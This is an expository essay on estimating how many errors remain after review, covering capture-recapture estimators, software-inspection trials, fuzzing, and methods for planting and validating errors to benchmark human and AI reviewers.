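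None of the four models fits reviewers who specialize. Even Mₜₕ assumes that a reviewer who is better at catching one error is better at catching all of them, which is false when one person checks the arithmetic and another checks the wording. Briand and colleagues mention an estimator that Ebrahimi proposed in 1997 to allow for reviewers who specialize or collaborate.

### The jackknife and Chao's estimator

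Two estimators for Mₕ use only the counts f₁, f₂ and so on, where f₁ is the number of errors that exactly one reviewer found and f₂ is the number that exactly two found. In the table, f₁ = 6 and f₂ = 3.

The *jackknife* is a general technique for reducing the bias of an estimate by leaving out part of the data and seeing how the result changes. *Estimation of the size of a closed population when capture probabilities vary* (Burnham and Overton, 1978) applied it to capture counts. Leaving out Reviewer 1 would lose errors 7, 8 and 9, and leaving out any one of the others would lose one error. The average loss is 1.5, so three reviewers find 10.5 errors on average and all four find 12.

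Now assume that the number of missed errors is inversely proportional to the number of reviewers. It must then be 6 with three reviewers and 4.5 with four, since both give the same total of 16.5. For t reviewers, the formula is

N ≈ D + f₁(t − 1)/t

This is the first-order jackknife. The second-order version allows the number of missed errors to fall along a more flexible curve:

N ≈ D + f₁(2t − 3)/t − f₂(t − 2)²/[t(t − 1)]

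In the example this is 12 + 7.5 − 1 = 18.5. Higher orders also use the errors found three or more times, and a statistical test helps to choose among the orders. The curve is assumed for convenience, and reviewers may not miss errors at that rate. In *Robust estimation of population size when capture probabilities vary among animals*, Burnham and Overton (1979) judged from simulations that the method is robust to moderate differences in catchability.

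Chao's estimator is

N ≈ D + f₁²/(2f₂)

or 12 + 36/6 = 18 in the example. To see where it comes from, let λ be the average number of reviewers who would catch a particular error. With many reviewers who each have a small chance of catching it, the probabilities that none, one or two of them do so are approximately e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. If λ is the same for all N errors, then f₁²/(2f₂) is about

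(Nλe^(−λ))²/(Nλ²e^(−λ)) = Ne^(−λ)

which is exactly the expected number of missed errors. If λ varies, the expected number of missed errors is larger than this. Chao's formula therefore estimates a lower bound on N, however the errors differ in difficulty.

Chao recommends at least five samples, and the example has only four reviewers. Dropping the approximation multiplies f₁²/(2f₂) by (t − 1)/t, which lowers the example's estimate from 18 to 16.5. The factor matters most for two reviewers. In the example with lists of 24 and 20, the original formula gives 16.7 remaining errors and the adjusted one gives 8.3, close to the Lincoln–Petersen figure of 8.

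Chao also gives a confidence interval, which runs from 13 to 46 in the four-reviewer example. The difference between 16.5 and 18.5 is trivial compared with that range. Twelve errors are too few for any of these estimators to be precise.

Suppose four reviewers read the document with 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones. On average they find 67 errors, so 33 remain. The estimated number remaining is less than one under M₀ and Mₜ, 11 with the first-order jackknife, 17 with the second-order jackknife, and 22 with Chao's original formula. The last three are estimators for Mₕ, which allows for heterogeneity. They are clearly better, but still too low.

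The trappers caught 76 of the penned rabbits, 43 once and 16 twice, so Chao's formula gives 76 + 43²/32 = 134, one short of the true number. Chao also used 14 data sets from a study of Edinburgh's 420 taxis. The jackknife was too low every time, with estimates from 192 to 407, and its 95% interval included 420 only once. Chao's estimates ranged from 253 to 691, and the version of the interval that Chao recommends included 420 in 13 of the 14 cases. Most of the taxis in those data had been seen only once or twice, which suits Chao's formula. But in Chao's simulations with ten samples, the jackknife usually did better.

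Both estimators can fail. Briand and colleagues found that the jackknife sometimes gives no estimate when there are few reviewers and their lists do not overlap. Chao's formula divides by zero when no error was found by exactly two reviewers. This can happen because the lists barely overlap or because nearly every error was found by at least three reviewers. A team can tell which has happened by looking at the table.

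### How real reviews break the assumptions

**Reviewers confer.** Suppose the two reviewers with lists of 24 and 20 errors talk, and the second adds four errors from the first one's list. The lists now have 24 errors each and share 16, so the estimated total is 36. The estimated number remaining falls from eight to four, even though the reviewers have still found only 32 errors between them. An organizer can prevent this by collecting the lists before the reviewers meet. A shared checklist is a harder problem because it can lead both reviewers to the same errors even if they never speak.

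**Two reports may describe the same error.** One reviewer may report a wrong total in a table while another reports the sentence that repeats it. In the inspections that Briand and colleagues studied, a single defect could appear in several places, so two people went through the lists together to remove duplicates. If the person matching the reports overlooks three of the 12 shared errors, the estimate rises from 40 to 53. If that person wrongly treats three pairs of different errors as the same, the estimate falls to 32. Otis and colleagues describe the equivalent of the first mistake in animal studies, where lost tags make a population look larger than it is.

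**False alarms look like hard errors.** Reviewers seldom raise the same false alarm, so most false alarms count as errors that one person found. If four false alarms are added to each list, the lists have 28 and 24 entries but still share 12. The estimated total is then 56, and the lists contain 40 different entries, so 16 errors seem to remain instead of eight. Chao's formula is especially sensitive because it squares f₁. If two of the six errors found once in the four-reviewer table were false alarms, removing them would lower the estimated number remaining from six to 2.7.

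Errors reported by only one reviewer therefore need the most careful checking. They are also the hardest to check, because a real error that only one expert noticed may look like a false alarm to everyone else. Briand and colleagues did not face this problem because they already knew all the defects in their documents.

**The author fixes errors between reviews.** If the author corrects half of the first reviewer's 24 errors before the second reviewer starts, the second can find only about six of the 12 errors that both would have found. The second list shrinks to 14, and the estimate rises to 24 × 14/6 = 56. With a document, giving both reviewers the same unchanged copy prevents this.

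Software companies usually cannot leave bugs unfixed just to estimate how many remain. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* deals with outside researchers who test a released version while the company's engineers work on the next one, and it suggests counting only bugs in code that the two versions share. To account for fixes, it models how quickly each group finds bugs and how quickly the company fixes them. A simple overlap estimate still works if enough open bugs were reported within a period that is short compared with the usual time to a fix. Over longer periods, the calculation must include the fixed bugs and the rates at which each group finds new ones. Those formulas assume constant rates, which the post describes as a first approximation.

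### Undiscovered behaviour in automated testing

The counts of things found once and twice are also useful when a single program does all the searching. A *fuzzer* tests software by running it on huge numbers of generated inputs, which may reveal a new path through the code, a new error message or a crash. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) treats each input as a sampled animal and each kind of behaviour as a species. A tester asking how many behaviours the tests have not yet shown is then in the position of an ecologist asking how many species are still undiscovered.

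Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs and found 1,000 paths through a program. Twenty of those paths came up once and ten came up twice. With so many samples, Chao's formula needs no correction, and it gives an estimate of at least 20²/(2 × 10) = 20 undiscovered paths. The rare paths matter most because a path that came up thousands of times is little help in estimating how many never came up.

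A tester can also estimate the chance that the next input will reveal a new behaviour. The usual estimate is the number of behaviours seen exactly once divided by the number of inputs, which here is 20 in a million, or one in 50,000. This helps the tester decide whether to keep testing without estimating the total number of behaviours.

Böhme tested such estimates on six open-source programs with the fuzzer AFL, for a combined running time of 8.2 months. The estimates had reasonably low bias and became more accurate as testing went on, even though AFL uses the results of earlier inputs to choose later ones, so its samples are not independent.

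If the fuzzer has found no security flaws, Böhme uses the chance of a new discovery as a measure of the remaining risk. This risk is per input and covers only flaws that the fuzzer can reach and recognize. Böhme's example of a limit a client might set is one in 100 million. In 2018 Google's testing service ran about 10 trillion inputs a day on more than 50 projects, or roughly 200 billion per project. At that rate, the service would find a flaw with a one-in-100-million chance per input in about a minute.

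## How accurate overlap estimates have been in software inspections

Eick and colleagues at Bell Labs introduced capture–recapture to software inspections in 1992, in reviews of requirements and designs. Inspectors read each document separately before meeting, and the researchers estimated the total number of defects from the overlap between their lists. Nobody knew how many defects the documents contained, so the researchers asked the inspectors whether the estimates seemed plausible, and the inspectors thought they did. Their agreement is weak evidence, since inspectors who have all overlooked the same defects will also think the document is cleaner than it is.

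Later researchers gave inspectors documents whose defects the researchers already knew. They measured the *relative error*, which is the estimated total minus the true total, divided by the true total. If a document has 30 defects and the estimate is 24, the relative error is −20%. As with planted errors, the estimate of how many defects remain has a larger relative error. If the inspectors found 20 of the 30 defects, an estimate of 24 implies that four remain instead of ten, which is 60% too low.

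The easiest way to know a document's defects is to plant them. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam (1995), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, used a text with 38 planted spelling and grammar mistakes, and the estimates were too low. Such a trial shows how well an estimator counts planted errors, but even a detectability ratio of 1 would not guarantee the same accuracy for natural errors, because the bias depends on how much errors differ in difficulty. If the planted errors are all about equally hard to catch, the method will look more accurate than it would be on natural errors. These trials therefore assume that planted errors vary in difficulty as much as natural ones do, which they could have helped to check.

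### Trials with two to six inspectors

Briand and colleagues used more realistic material, from two experiments at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in 1994 and 1995. Groups of 12 and 13 software professionals read requirements documents of 16 to 27 pages for a cash machine, a parking garage and two satellite ground systems. The experimenters revised the documents between the experiments, so Briand and colleagues counted them as eight documents, with 15 to 29 defects each. The experimenters had put back natural defects, which people had made while writing the documents or discovered later in development. Using natural defects is better than inventing them, although any set of known natural defects is skewed toward those that are easier to find.

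Six to eight people read each document. To see how team size affects the estimate, Briand and colleagues later grouped these readers into every possible team, which gave 139 pairs, 211 teams of three and 195 teams of four. Many of these teams share members, so they provide less evidence than the same number of separate teams would. The table shows the median relative errors for small teams.

| Estimator | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
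|---|---|---|
| M₀ (all defects and inspectors alike) | −36% | −28% |
| Mₜ (inspectors differ), maximum likelihood | −45% | −34% |
| Mₕ (defects differ), jackknife | −52% | −28% |

The jackknife allows for heterogeneity, but it did worst with two inspectors because its formula limits how high the estimate can go. With two lists, it takes the number of different defects found and adds half the number that only one inspector found, so the estimate can never exceed one and a half times the number found. If the pair has found less than two thirds of the defects, the estimate must be too low.

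Briand and colleagues considered a median error of more than 20% in either direction too large for practical use. Chao's estimator for Mₕ came closer to the true number on average but occasionally gave extreme overestimates. The largest overestimate from any method with three inspectors was 15 times the true number. The study concluded that no estimator was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors, as Briand and colleagues had found in 1997.

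With four or more inspectors, the median error fell to between 5% and 16% for methods that allow some defects to be easier to find than others. Allowing for differences between inspectors helped much less, perhaps because all of NASA's inspectors were experienced. The researchers recommended the jackknife, partly because it nearly always produces an estimate. It failed for 0.5% of teams with two or three inspectors and for none of the larger teams, while Chao's estimator failed for 12.8% of the smaller teams and 3.9% of the larger ones. When the researchers reduced the number of defects to fewer than 12, Chao's estimator failed for 20% of four-person teams.

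Padberg's *Empirical Interval Estimates for the Defect Content After an Inspection* lists the results of 16 inspections from the same experiments, each by a full group of six to eight people. (Padberg's data include one more defect in the cash-machine and parking-garage documents.) The individual maximum-likelihood estimates for Mₜ were between 0% and 67% too low. In the worst case, the group found six of 18 defects and the estimate was also six, which implied that none remained when 12 did.

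Across all 16 inspections, the groups found 259 of 358 defects. The estimates add up to 274, so they accounted for only 15 of the 99 missed defects. Two estimates were exactly right, but in both cases the group had already found all 15 defects. Padberg calls the good estimates coincidental, because the method tends to give a total not much larger than the number already found.

Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues (2004), in *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, found that most software-engineering research on capture–recapture had evaluated estimators, and that most of those studies recommended the jackknife. In an earlier simulation with five inspectors and 100 defects, Vander Wiel and Votta had found that the jackknife tended to severely overestimate the number of defects. The 2004 review also found little experience of using capture–recapture in practice.

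Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, tested the estimators on naturally occurring defects in requirements documents from a university course, which students later used to build software. The estimates were too low after one inspection and too high after a second. The low estimates agree with the trials on known defects, but the high ones are harder to interpret. Any count of natural defects may be incomplete, so an estimate above the count could be closer to the true number.

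All of these trials used human inspectors, and the latest dates from 2008, so they don't show how accurate the estimates would be for AI reviewers. Two runs of the same model might well miss the same errors, and an estimate of the remaining errors based on their overlap would then again be too low.

### Correcting estimates with past inspections

If estimates are too low because some defects are easier to catch than others, sorting the defects by difficulty and estimating each group separately can help. In the earlier example with 50 easy and 50 hard errors, this would give the correct number for each group, 45 × 45/40.5 = 50 and 5 × 5/0.5 = 50.

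In a real inspection nobody knows which errors are hard to find, so Wohlin and colleagues grouped them by how many inspectors had found them. Separating the errors found by more than 40% of inspectors from the rest improved the estimate, but it was still too low. When they instead separated the errors that only one inspector had found, the estimate was too high. The estimate depends on the cutoff, and researchers need experience from other inspections to choose it.

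In *An Experimental Evaluation of an Experience-Based Capture-Recapture Method in Software Code Inspections*, Runeson and Wohlin (1998) used such experience to set the correction and tested the method on C programs. The method gave significantly better estimates than maximum likelihood, and its estimates were not very sensitive to changes in the inspection data.

Briand and colleagues tried a simpler correction, scaling up new estimates to offset the typical error in past ones. With two inspectors, the jackknife's estimates were typically 52% too low, so a new one would be divided by 0.48. The researchers tested this by correcting each document's estimates with the median error on the other documents. But multiplying every estimate by about 2.1 also magnifies the differences between them. An estimate that was 60% too low becomes 17% too low, but one that was 30% too low becomes 46% too high,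 and one that was exactly right becomes more than twice the true number. For pairs of inspectors, the correction increased the variance of the jackknife's relative error by a factor of 3.7.

The researchers concluded that this kind of calibration does not work. In the combined results for three inspectors, the median error was close to zero, and for two of the three estimators more than half of the corrected estimates were within 20% of the truth. But for individual documents, the correction left some estimates much too low and made others much too high, and these errors cancelled out in the combined figures.

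Data from past inspections can help correct an estimation error only if the error recurs. The NASA errors did not recur, even for the same material. In Padberg's list, the estimate for one satellite document was 67% too low in 1994 and exactly right for the revised version in 1995. In Runeson and Wohlin's experiment, by contrast, the maximum-likelihood estimates were consistently too high, which they attributed to the inspectors having found nearly all the defects. Past data probably helped partly because the errors were consistent. It may also have helped because they used it to group the defects instead of multiplying every estimate by the same number.

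With a confidence interval, a team can at least see that an estimate is uncertain. In *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002) used data from two inspection experiments to test intervals based on the log-normal distribution, and worked out when a team can trust them. If an estimate is strongly biased, the interval must be very wide to include the true number of defects. When the group found six of 18 defects and the estimate was six, the interval would have had to extend to 18, three times the estimate.

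### Curves, past catch rates and inspectors' guesses

Wohlin and Runeson also proposed a method that does not assume that reviewers are independent, which Briand, El Emam and Freimut (1998) explain in *A Comparison and Integration of Capture-Recapture Models and the Detection Profile Method*. The team counts how many inspectors found each defect, sorts the defects from most to least often found, and fits a falling exponential curve to the counts. The estimated total is the last position at which the curve is at or above 0.5. In one example the curve is 5.155 × e^(−0.087x), which reaches 0.5 between the 26th and 27th defects, so the estimate is 26.

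Curve-fitting can greatly overestimate the number of defects when inspectors have found most of them. In one inspection they found 13 of 15 defects, each at least twice, but the fitted curve fell so slowly that the estimate was 28. Briand and colleagues therefore suggested a stricter rule for when to fit an exponential curve rather than a straight line. They also devised a procedure for choosing between curve-fitting and capture–recapture. On four versions of the NASA satellite documents, this procedure was as accurate as either method alone and avoided the extreme errors.

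In Padberg's comparison, the original curve-fitting method had an average error of 14% on the cash-machine and parking-garage documents, compared with 22% for the Mₜ estimates. On the satellite documents, its average error was 58%, compared with 26% for the Mₜ estimates, and its individual estimates ranged from 61% too low to 113% too high.

Padberg's own method uses data from past inspections. For each one, it records what share of the defects the group found and how much the individual inspectors' catch rates varied, and sorts both figures into bands. For a new inspection, it works out which bands each possible total number of defects would put the inspection in, and favors the totals whose combination of bands was most common in the past. In one inspection of the cash-machine document, six people found 23 different defects. The method favored totals of 29 and 33 to 38. Padberg takes the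 lowest favored total, so the estimate was 29, and the true number was 30.

This gave an average error of only 6.6% for the eight inspections of the cash-machine and parking-garage documents. Padberg discarded all the estimates for the eight inspections of the satellite documents because past results provided too little support for them. The test also favors the method, because past inspections of the same document helped to produce each estimate and Padberg chose the lowest total after comparing three options on the same data.

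A much cruder rule does almost as well on the first eight inspections. For each one, it divides the number of defects found by the average share found in the other seven, and its average error is about 9%. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from these groups always finding between 61% and 86% of the defects. For the satellite documents, the share ranged from 33% to 100%, so a past average would have helped little.

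The simplest alternative is to ask the inspectors. El Emam, Laitenberger and Harbich (1999), in *The Application of Subjective Estimates of Effectiveness to Controlling Software Inspections*, had 30 engineers at Bosch Telecom each look for defects in one of three C modules, which contained 8 to 11 known defects. Experienced developers had planted most of these, and the researchers added to the count others that the participants discovered. Each engineer then guessed what percentage of the defects they had found. The totals implied by these guesses had a median error of zero, and the middle half were between 25% too low and 21% too high. With so few defects in each module, this does not show that people can judge their own catch rate in a long document. Still, the guesses gave more accurate totals than the overlap between two lists did at NASA, and the method needs only one inspector.

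### Deciding whether to inspect again

El-Emam and Laitenberger cite a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of the respondents had never reinspected anything. They describe a rule in which the team divides the number of defects found by the estimated total and passes the document if the result reaches a chosen threshold. One threshold they use is 57%, the average share of defects that code inspections find, according to a literature review.

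An inaccurate estimate can still lead to the right decision. For a document with 30 defects and a threshold of 57%, the table shows how large the error can be before the decision becomes wrong.

| Defects found | True share | Right decision | Estimates that lead to it | Error the decision tolerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | inspect again | 18 or more | 40% too low, or any overestimate |
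| 16 | 53% | inspect again | 29 or more | 3% too low, or any overestimate |
| 20 | 67% | pass | 35 or fewer | 17% too high, or any underestimate |
| 28 | 93% | pass | 49 or fewer | 63% too high, or any underestimate |

Underestimating the number of defects is harmless when the inspection was good enough, but after a poor inspection it can lead a team to pass the document. Briand and colleagues note that this mistake may do substantially more harm than an unnecessary reinspection.

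El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated the decision for two inspectors and 30 defects under 48 combinations of inspector ability and defect difficulty, running 1,000 inspections for each. Chapman's estimator did best overall, but with the 57% threshold it led to the right decision at least 70% of the time in only eight combinations. In 29 combinations, it led to the right decision less than half the time.

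They recommend the estimator because it usually does better than never reinspecting. That rule is easy to beat, since in 38 of the conditions the pair would find less than 57% of the defects on average. Always reinspecting would have been right more often than the estimator in all 38, and never reinspecting would have been right up to nine percentage points more often in eight of the other ten. A team that already knows whether its inspections are usually good enough would therefore gain little from the estimate. However, the simulation may understate how well real teams do, because some of its pairs found fewer than 10% of the defects.

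A team can also allow for underestimation by raising the threshold. If its estimates are always 20% too low, requiring an estimated share of 71% is equivalent to requiring a true share of 57%. But Briand and colleagues tried the same correction, and this one fails in the same way if the size of the error varies between documents.

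## Making the errors to plant

Planting errors works with a single reviewer, whereas the overlap estimates from NASA's inspections were too inaccurate with fewer than four reviewers. But planting works only if the planted errors are about as hard to catch as natural ones, and that depends largely on how the organizer makes them. The organizer has to list the types of error that matter, decide how many of each to plant and where, and make the changes. They then have to check that each change is an error and isn't obviously planted, record it, and remove it after the review.

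### Types, quotas and places

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted four types of error in 74 papers from fields such as econometrics, genomics and particle physics. Surface errors are small changes to formulas, such as a plus sign changed to a minus. Claim errors are false statements, such as a theorem missing one of its conditions. Reasoning errors are faulty steps in a proof. Experimental errors include reversing cause and effect, or running an analysis many times and reporting the best result.

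The best reviewer in the study was the language model GPT-5.5 running inside OpenAIReview, an open-source program from the Chicago Human+AI Lab. It caught 85% of the experimental errors, 83% of the claim errors, 70% of the reasoning errors and 47% of the surface errors. The quota for each error type therefore strongly affects the overall catch rate. This reviewer would catch about 56 of 100 errors if 75 were surface errors and 25 were claim errors, but about 74 if the quotas were reversed.

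A log of errors found earlier in similar material can guide how many errors of each type to plant, although such a log contains too few of the hard-to-find ones. Reporting a separate catch rate for each type lets readers recalculate the estimated total for a different mix.

A fixed list of error types leaves out any type that nobody thought of. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to extract each paper's main claims and then write errors that undermine them. This allows any kind of error that can undermine a claim, but researchers can't control the proportion of each type, and minor errors are excluded.

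The places for planted errors should be chosen at random. Nguyen and colleagues used a simple program to list eligible places and allowed only suitable errors in each. Circular reasoning, for example, could appear only in a proof. A language model then chose among the places. They found that it had altered 44% of the longest equations but 22% of the shortest, and 43% of the equations near the end of a paper but 29% of those near the beginning. They call this bias modest, but a random draw from the same list would have removed it.

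### Four ways to make the change

A person who knows the subject can write errors by hand. This is slow, and Xi and colleagues mention an earlier study by Liu and Shah that used only 13 hand-made papers. How hard the errors are to find also depends on what the writer thinks a good error is. One person may aim for subtle errors, as OpenAI's programmers did, while someone in a hurry may produce typos.

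Fixed rules remove the writer's taste. In software, a rule of this kind is a *mutation operator*, and each altered copy of the program is a *mutant*. Pitest, a tool for Java programs, has an operator that replaces "<" with "<=". Consider these three lines:

```
if (age < 18) {
    refuse();
}
```

The operator changes the first line to `if (age <= 18) {`, and the program now refuses people who are exactly 18. Anyone who applies the same rule to the same program gets the same mutants. But this method produces only errors that somebody has written a rule for, and nearly all of those errors are small and local.

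A language model can write more varied errors, including errors in prose. Developers usually constrain it with detailed instructions. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) requires the model to plant one bug of a named type by adding, deleting or modifying a single line, and to avoid easy bugs such as typos. That last instruction raises the difficulty by an unknown amount.

The organizer can also put back natural errors that people found earlier, as the NASA experimenters did. These are real mistakes, but they tend to be the ones that are easier to find, and collecting them takes work. Xi and colleagues point out that notes on withdrawn papers often don't identify the exact error. The correction may also have been in an AI reviewer's training data.

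In *BugPilot*, Sonwane, White and colleagues (2025) compared bugs from several of these sources. They also told Claude Sonnet 4 to add a new feature to a program, rather than insert a bug, and kept the result whenever the new code broke an existing test. These bugs were accidental, as most natural bugs are. The table shows the average size of each kind of bug and how often the same model could fix it.

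| Origin of the bugs | Files changed | Net lines changed | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural bugs from GitHub (SWE-bench Verified) | 1.2 | 6 | 71% |
| Human edits that researchers undid (R2E-Gym) | 2.6 | 36 | 64% |
| Rules and rewriting by a model (SWE-Smith) | 1.2 | −3 | 66% |
| Model told to insert a bug | 1.3 | 12 | 55% |
| Accidents while adding a feature | 4.2 | 416 | 41% |

The deliberate bugs were mostly of two types: faulty bookkeeping, and code that changes data it should have copied. The rule-based set had too many errors in logic and conditions. The accidents had a mix of types close to that of human edits, which Sonwane and colleagues take as evidence that they are more natural. In size and difficulty, however, the accidents were the furthest from the natural bugs. (GPT-4o found the deliberate bugs harder than the accidents, fixing 13% and 19% of them.)

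These percentages measure how often bugs were fixed from a description, not how often a reviewer would notice them. They still show that artificial bugs can have a realistic mix of types without being realistically difficult. Each artificial bug also had to make a test fail, which excludes bugs that tests miss and that a human reviewer might be needed to find.

### Changes that alter nothing

Some changes look like errors but have no effect. These three lines keep track of the highest price so far:

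```
if (price > highest) {
    highest = price;
}
```

Replacing ">" with ">=" affects only the case where the two prices are equal, and there the program replaces a number with the same number, so the result is the same. A mutant that always behaves exactly like the original is an *equivalent mutant*. No test can detect it, and a reviewer who passes over it has made no mistake. *Large Language Models for Multi-Lingual Equivalent Mutant Detection* (2026) explains that a set of tests cannot score 100% unless someone first filters these mutants out.

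Counting planted changes that alter nothing inflates the miss rate. Suppose an organizer plants 100 changes, ten of which alter nothing, and the reviewer catches 72 of the other 90. The true miss rate is 20%, but counting all 100 changes raises it to 28%. If the reviewer also found 30 natural errors, Mills's formula gives 7.5 remaining errors with the correct rate and 11.7 with the inflated one.

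With software, the organizer can confirm many errors by running the program. *WitnessGym* (2026) counts a planted bug only if it makes a given test command fail. The model that plants the bug may not change the tests and may run the command at most three times. In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a model plant up to 60 bugs in programs that train machine-learning models. They then used ablation, which means removing changes to see their effect, to identify the bugs that lowered the trained model's performance. Without that step, a reviewer could lose marks for ignoring a harmless change.

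Nobody can run a paragraph of prose, so confirming an error there requires a judgment. Nguyen and colleagues had a second language model answer four yes-or-no questions about each change:

- Is the altered passage well formed when read on its own?
- Does anything in the paper give a concrete basis for judging it?
- Does the change contradict that evidence?
- Is it merely a typo or a cosmetic change, such as renaming a variable?

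They kept a change only if the first three answers were yes and the fourth was no. But an obvious flaw of method, such as choosing the analysis after seeing the results, did not need another passage to contradict it.

### Two pipelines for scientific papers

Xi and colleagues began with 623 papers from ICML 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. They wanted papers that had passed peer review, so that reviewers would be less likely to report a natural error instead of the planted one. They also wanted recent papers that the AI reviewers were unlikely to have seen in training.

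Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5 planted errors separately. Each model wrote one error for every claim it had extracted from a paper, changing several passages if necessary to keep the text coherent. Fresh sessions of the same model then filtered the errors. The table shows how many were left after each step.

| Step | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Model writes the errors | 4,025 | 9,154 |
| Model confirms that each is an error | 4,008 | 9,105 |
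| Model judges that it is not too easy | 3,373 | 1,722 |
| Program finds the passage to replace | 2,971 | 1,358 |
| Model tries to find the error and fails | 1,560 | 632 |
| Altered paper compiles as a PDF | 1,287 (32%) | 468 (5%) |

The researchers then picked one surviving error per paper, which gave 713 altered papers.

One of the planted errors is in a paper about reviewers who collude to get assigned each other's papers. The score used to assign reviewers is half the similarity between the reviewer's work and the paper, doubled if the reviewer bids for the paper. Gemini changed the doubling to an addition of 0.1. At a typical similarity of 0.52, a bid raises the score from 0.26 to 0.52 in the original version, but only to 0.36 in the altered one. The paper's finding that colluders got up to 30% of the papers they wanted no longer follows from the method it describes.

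GPT 5 was the best of five AI reviewers, catching 39% of the errors when it could list ten suspicious passages per paper. The others caught between 20% and 35%. These rates are low partly because the filters removed easy errors on purpose, so they are a poor guide to how many ordinary errors the models would miss. In the "not too easy" step, the model had to reject any error that an AI reviewer would catch more than about 20% of the time. When the model later looked for its own errors, it found about half of those still left, and the researchers discarded them all.

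Filtering for difficulty tends to keep changes that are not errors, because nobody can find an error that isn't there. If ten of 1,000 changes are not errors, and the filters keep all ten but only 90 of the genuine errors, then 10% of the final set is invalid. Xi and colleagues checked 59 of the surviving changes from each model by hand and judged 53 of Gemini's and 57 of GPT 5's to be valid errors. The problem was not severe, but about 7% of the changes they checked were invalid, even though the automatic validity check had rejected only about 0.5% of the changes it examined.

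Scoring was lenient in one respect, since a reviewer got credit for quoting roughly the right passage, whatever the reason. For example, the model Grok 4 got credit for the collusion error because the sixth passage on its list contained the altered formula, although a second model judging the answers had not accepted the answer.

Nguyen and colleagues filtered far less. They had Gemini 3 Flash Preview write 3,670 errors, giving it about 200 characters of text on either side of each place to be changed. A program discarded changes that were identical to the original, overlapped with another change or broke the formatting, which left 3,577. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered the four questions, and 3,365 errors, or 92% of those written, went into the papers. The median paper received 46 errors, compared with one per paper in *FLAWS*.

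The difference between 92% and 5% comes more from the filters' purposes than from the quality of the errors. Nguyen and colleagues removed typos and changes that were not errors, but kept easy errors. One of them checked 40 of the planted errors by hand, ten of each type, and judged 33 valid (82.5%, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 93%), two not errors and five ambiguous. Some of the bad ones arose because the program had cut a number in the wrong place, which left one altered formula with two powers of ten in a row.

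The best reviewer caught 71.6% of the planted errors in a subset of 24 papers. If 17.5% of the planted errors were not clearly errors, its catch rate for genuine errors could be anywhere from 66%, if it caught all the doubtful ones, to 87%, if it caught none of them. The commercial system Reviewer3, which reports only a few high-priority problems per paper, caught 26.5%. Six models running in OpenAIReview together caught 83.3%, and some of the planted errors that all six missed may not have been errors.

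Nguyen and colleagues also warn that the models that wrote and checked the errors may share blind spots with the models that reviewed the papers. The planted errors would then be ones that language models readily notice, and the catch rate would be too high. Discarding every error that the writing model can find, as in *FLAWS*, biases the catch rate downward. Using a different model to write the errors helps with both problems, but only to the extent that the models really differ.

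### How planted errors give themselves away

A reviewer can catch a planted error for the wrong reason, by noticing that someone has altered the text. The most obvious sign is a change of style. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), the instructions for planting bugs forbid comments that announce the bug. *Tricky²* (2026) bans all changes to comments and formatting. In prose, an altered sentence may be longer or smoother than the sentences around it, especially when a model rewrites a human author's sentence.

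Contradictions are harder to avoid. An author who uses a wrong formula will usually calculate the results with it, so the paper is wrong but consistent. When someone plants a wrong formula afterwards, the results still come from the right one, so a reviewer can find the error by comparing the two passages without understanding either. Nguyen and colleagues' checklist favors such errors, because the main way to confirm that a change is an error is to find a contradiction elsewhere in the paper. The planted errors that are easiest to confirm may therefore be the least like natural ones. Altering every affected passage reduces the problem but takes much more work. An organizer who deletes text also has to check for passages that refer to it.

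Repetition also reveals which items are planted. Companies that pay people to label data online often mix in *known-answer questions*, also called gold or golden questions, to check whether workers are paying attention. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) cites work by Checco and colleagues showing that workers who collude can defeat this check.

Workers can identify known-answer questions by comparing lists if the stock is small. Suppose each worker gets ten questions from a stock of 20 known-answer questions and 90 from a pool of 10,000 ordinary ones. Two workers will share, on average, five known-answer questions and fewer than one ordinary question, so nearly every question they have in common is a test. With a stock of 1,000 known-answer questions, they would share only about 0.1 of them on average and learn almost nothing from the overlap. Oleson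 and colleagues proposed producing such questions automatically by altering data that people had already labeled, which makes a large stock practical. The equivalent for planted errors is to write new ones for every review and never reuse a document with the same reviewers.

### Testing for leaks

Xi and colleagues' annotators saw no surface inconsistencies in the 118 alterations they checked, but they knew which text had been altered. To test whether surface cues reveal the alterations, annotators would have to pick them out of a page of otherwise untouched text, which is harder.

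To test whether the editing is visible, the organizer can show a fresh reader altered and unaltered passages and ask which ones someone has changed. The test needs *sham edits*, changes made by the same person or model in the same way that leave the meaning intact, because a good reader may recognize other altered passages by their errors, as a reviewer should. If readers can tell sham edits from untouched text, the editing is visible. In software, equivalent mutants, which change a program's code but not its behavior, serve well as sham edits.

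Suppose the organizer prepares 100 passages and tosses a coin to decide whether each one gets a sham edit. A reader who is guessing will get about 50 right, and will get 59 or more right only about 4% of the time, so a score that high is fairly good evidence of a leak. A lower score is weaker evidence that there is no leak, because a reader whose true accuracy is 60% would still score below 59 in more than a third of such tests.

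A classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into groups, can run the same test on thousands of passages. The organizer trains it on some documents and tests it on others, so that it can't succeed by memorizing the text. It may pick up patterns that no human reviewer would notice, such as slightly unusual punctuation. These patterns matter less for a human reviewer than for an AI one.

If the editing style gives away the planted errors, the organizer can rewrite them or spread sham edits, which change the wording without adding an error, throughout the document. Sham edits also help detect this problem during the review. A reviewer who flags 10% of them but only 2% of untouched passages is reacting to the editing, and probably found some of the planted errors that way too.

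### What to tell reviewers

Instructions affect what reviewers find. Xi and colleagues note that in Liu and Shah's study, GPT-4 had trouble finding the flaws when asked for a general review but did better when asked to look for errors. A test should therefore use the same instructions the reviewer gets in ordinary work.

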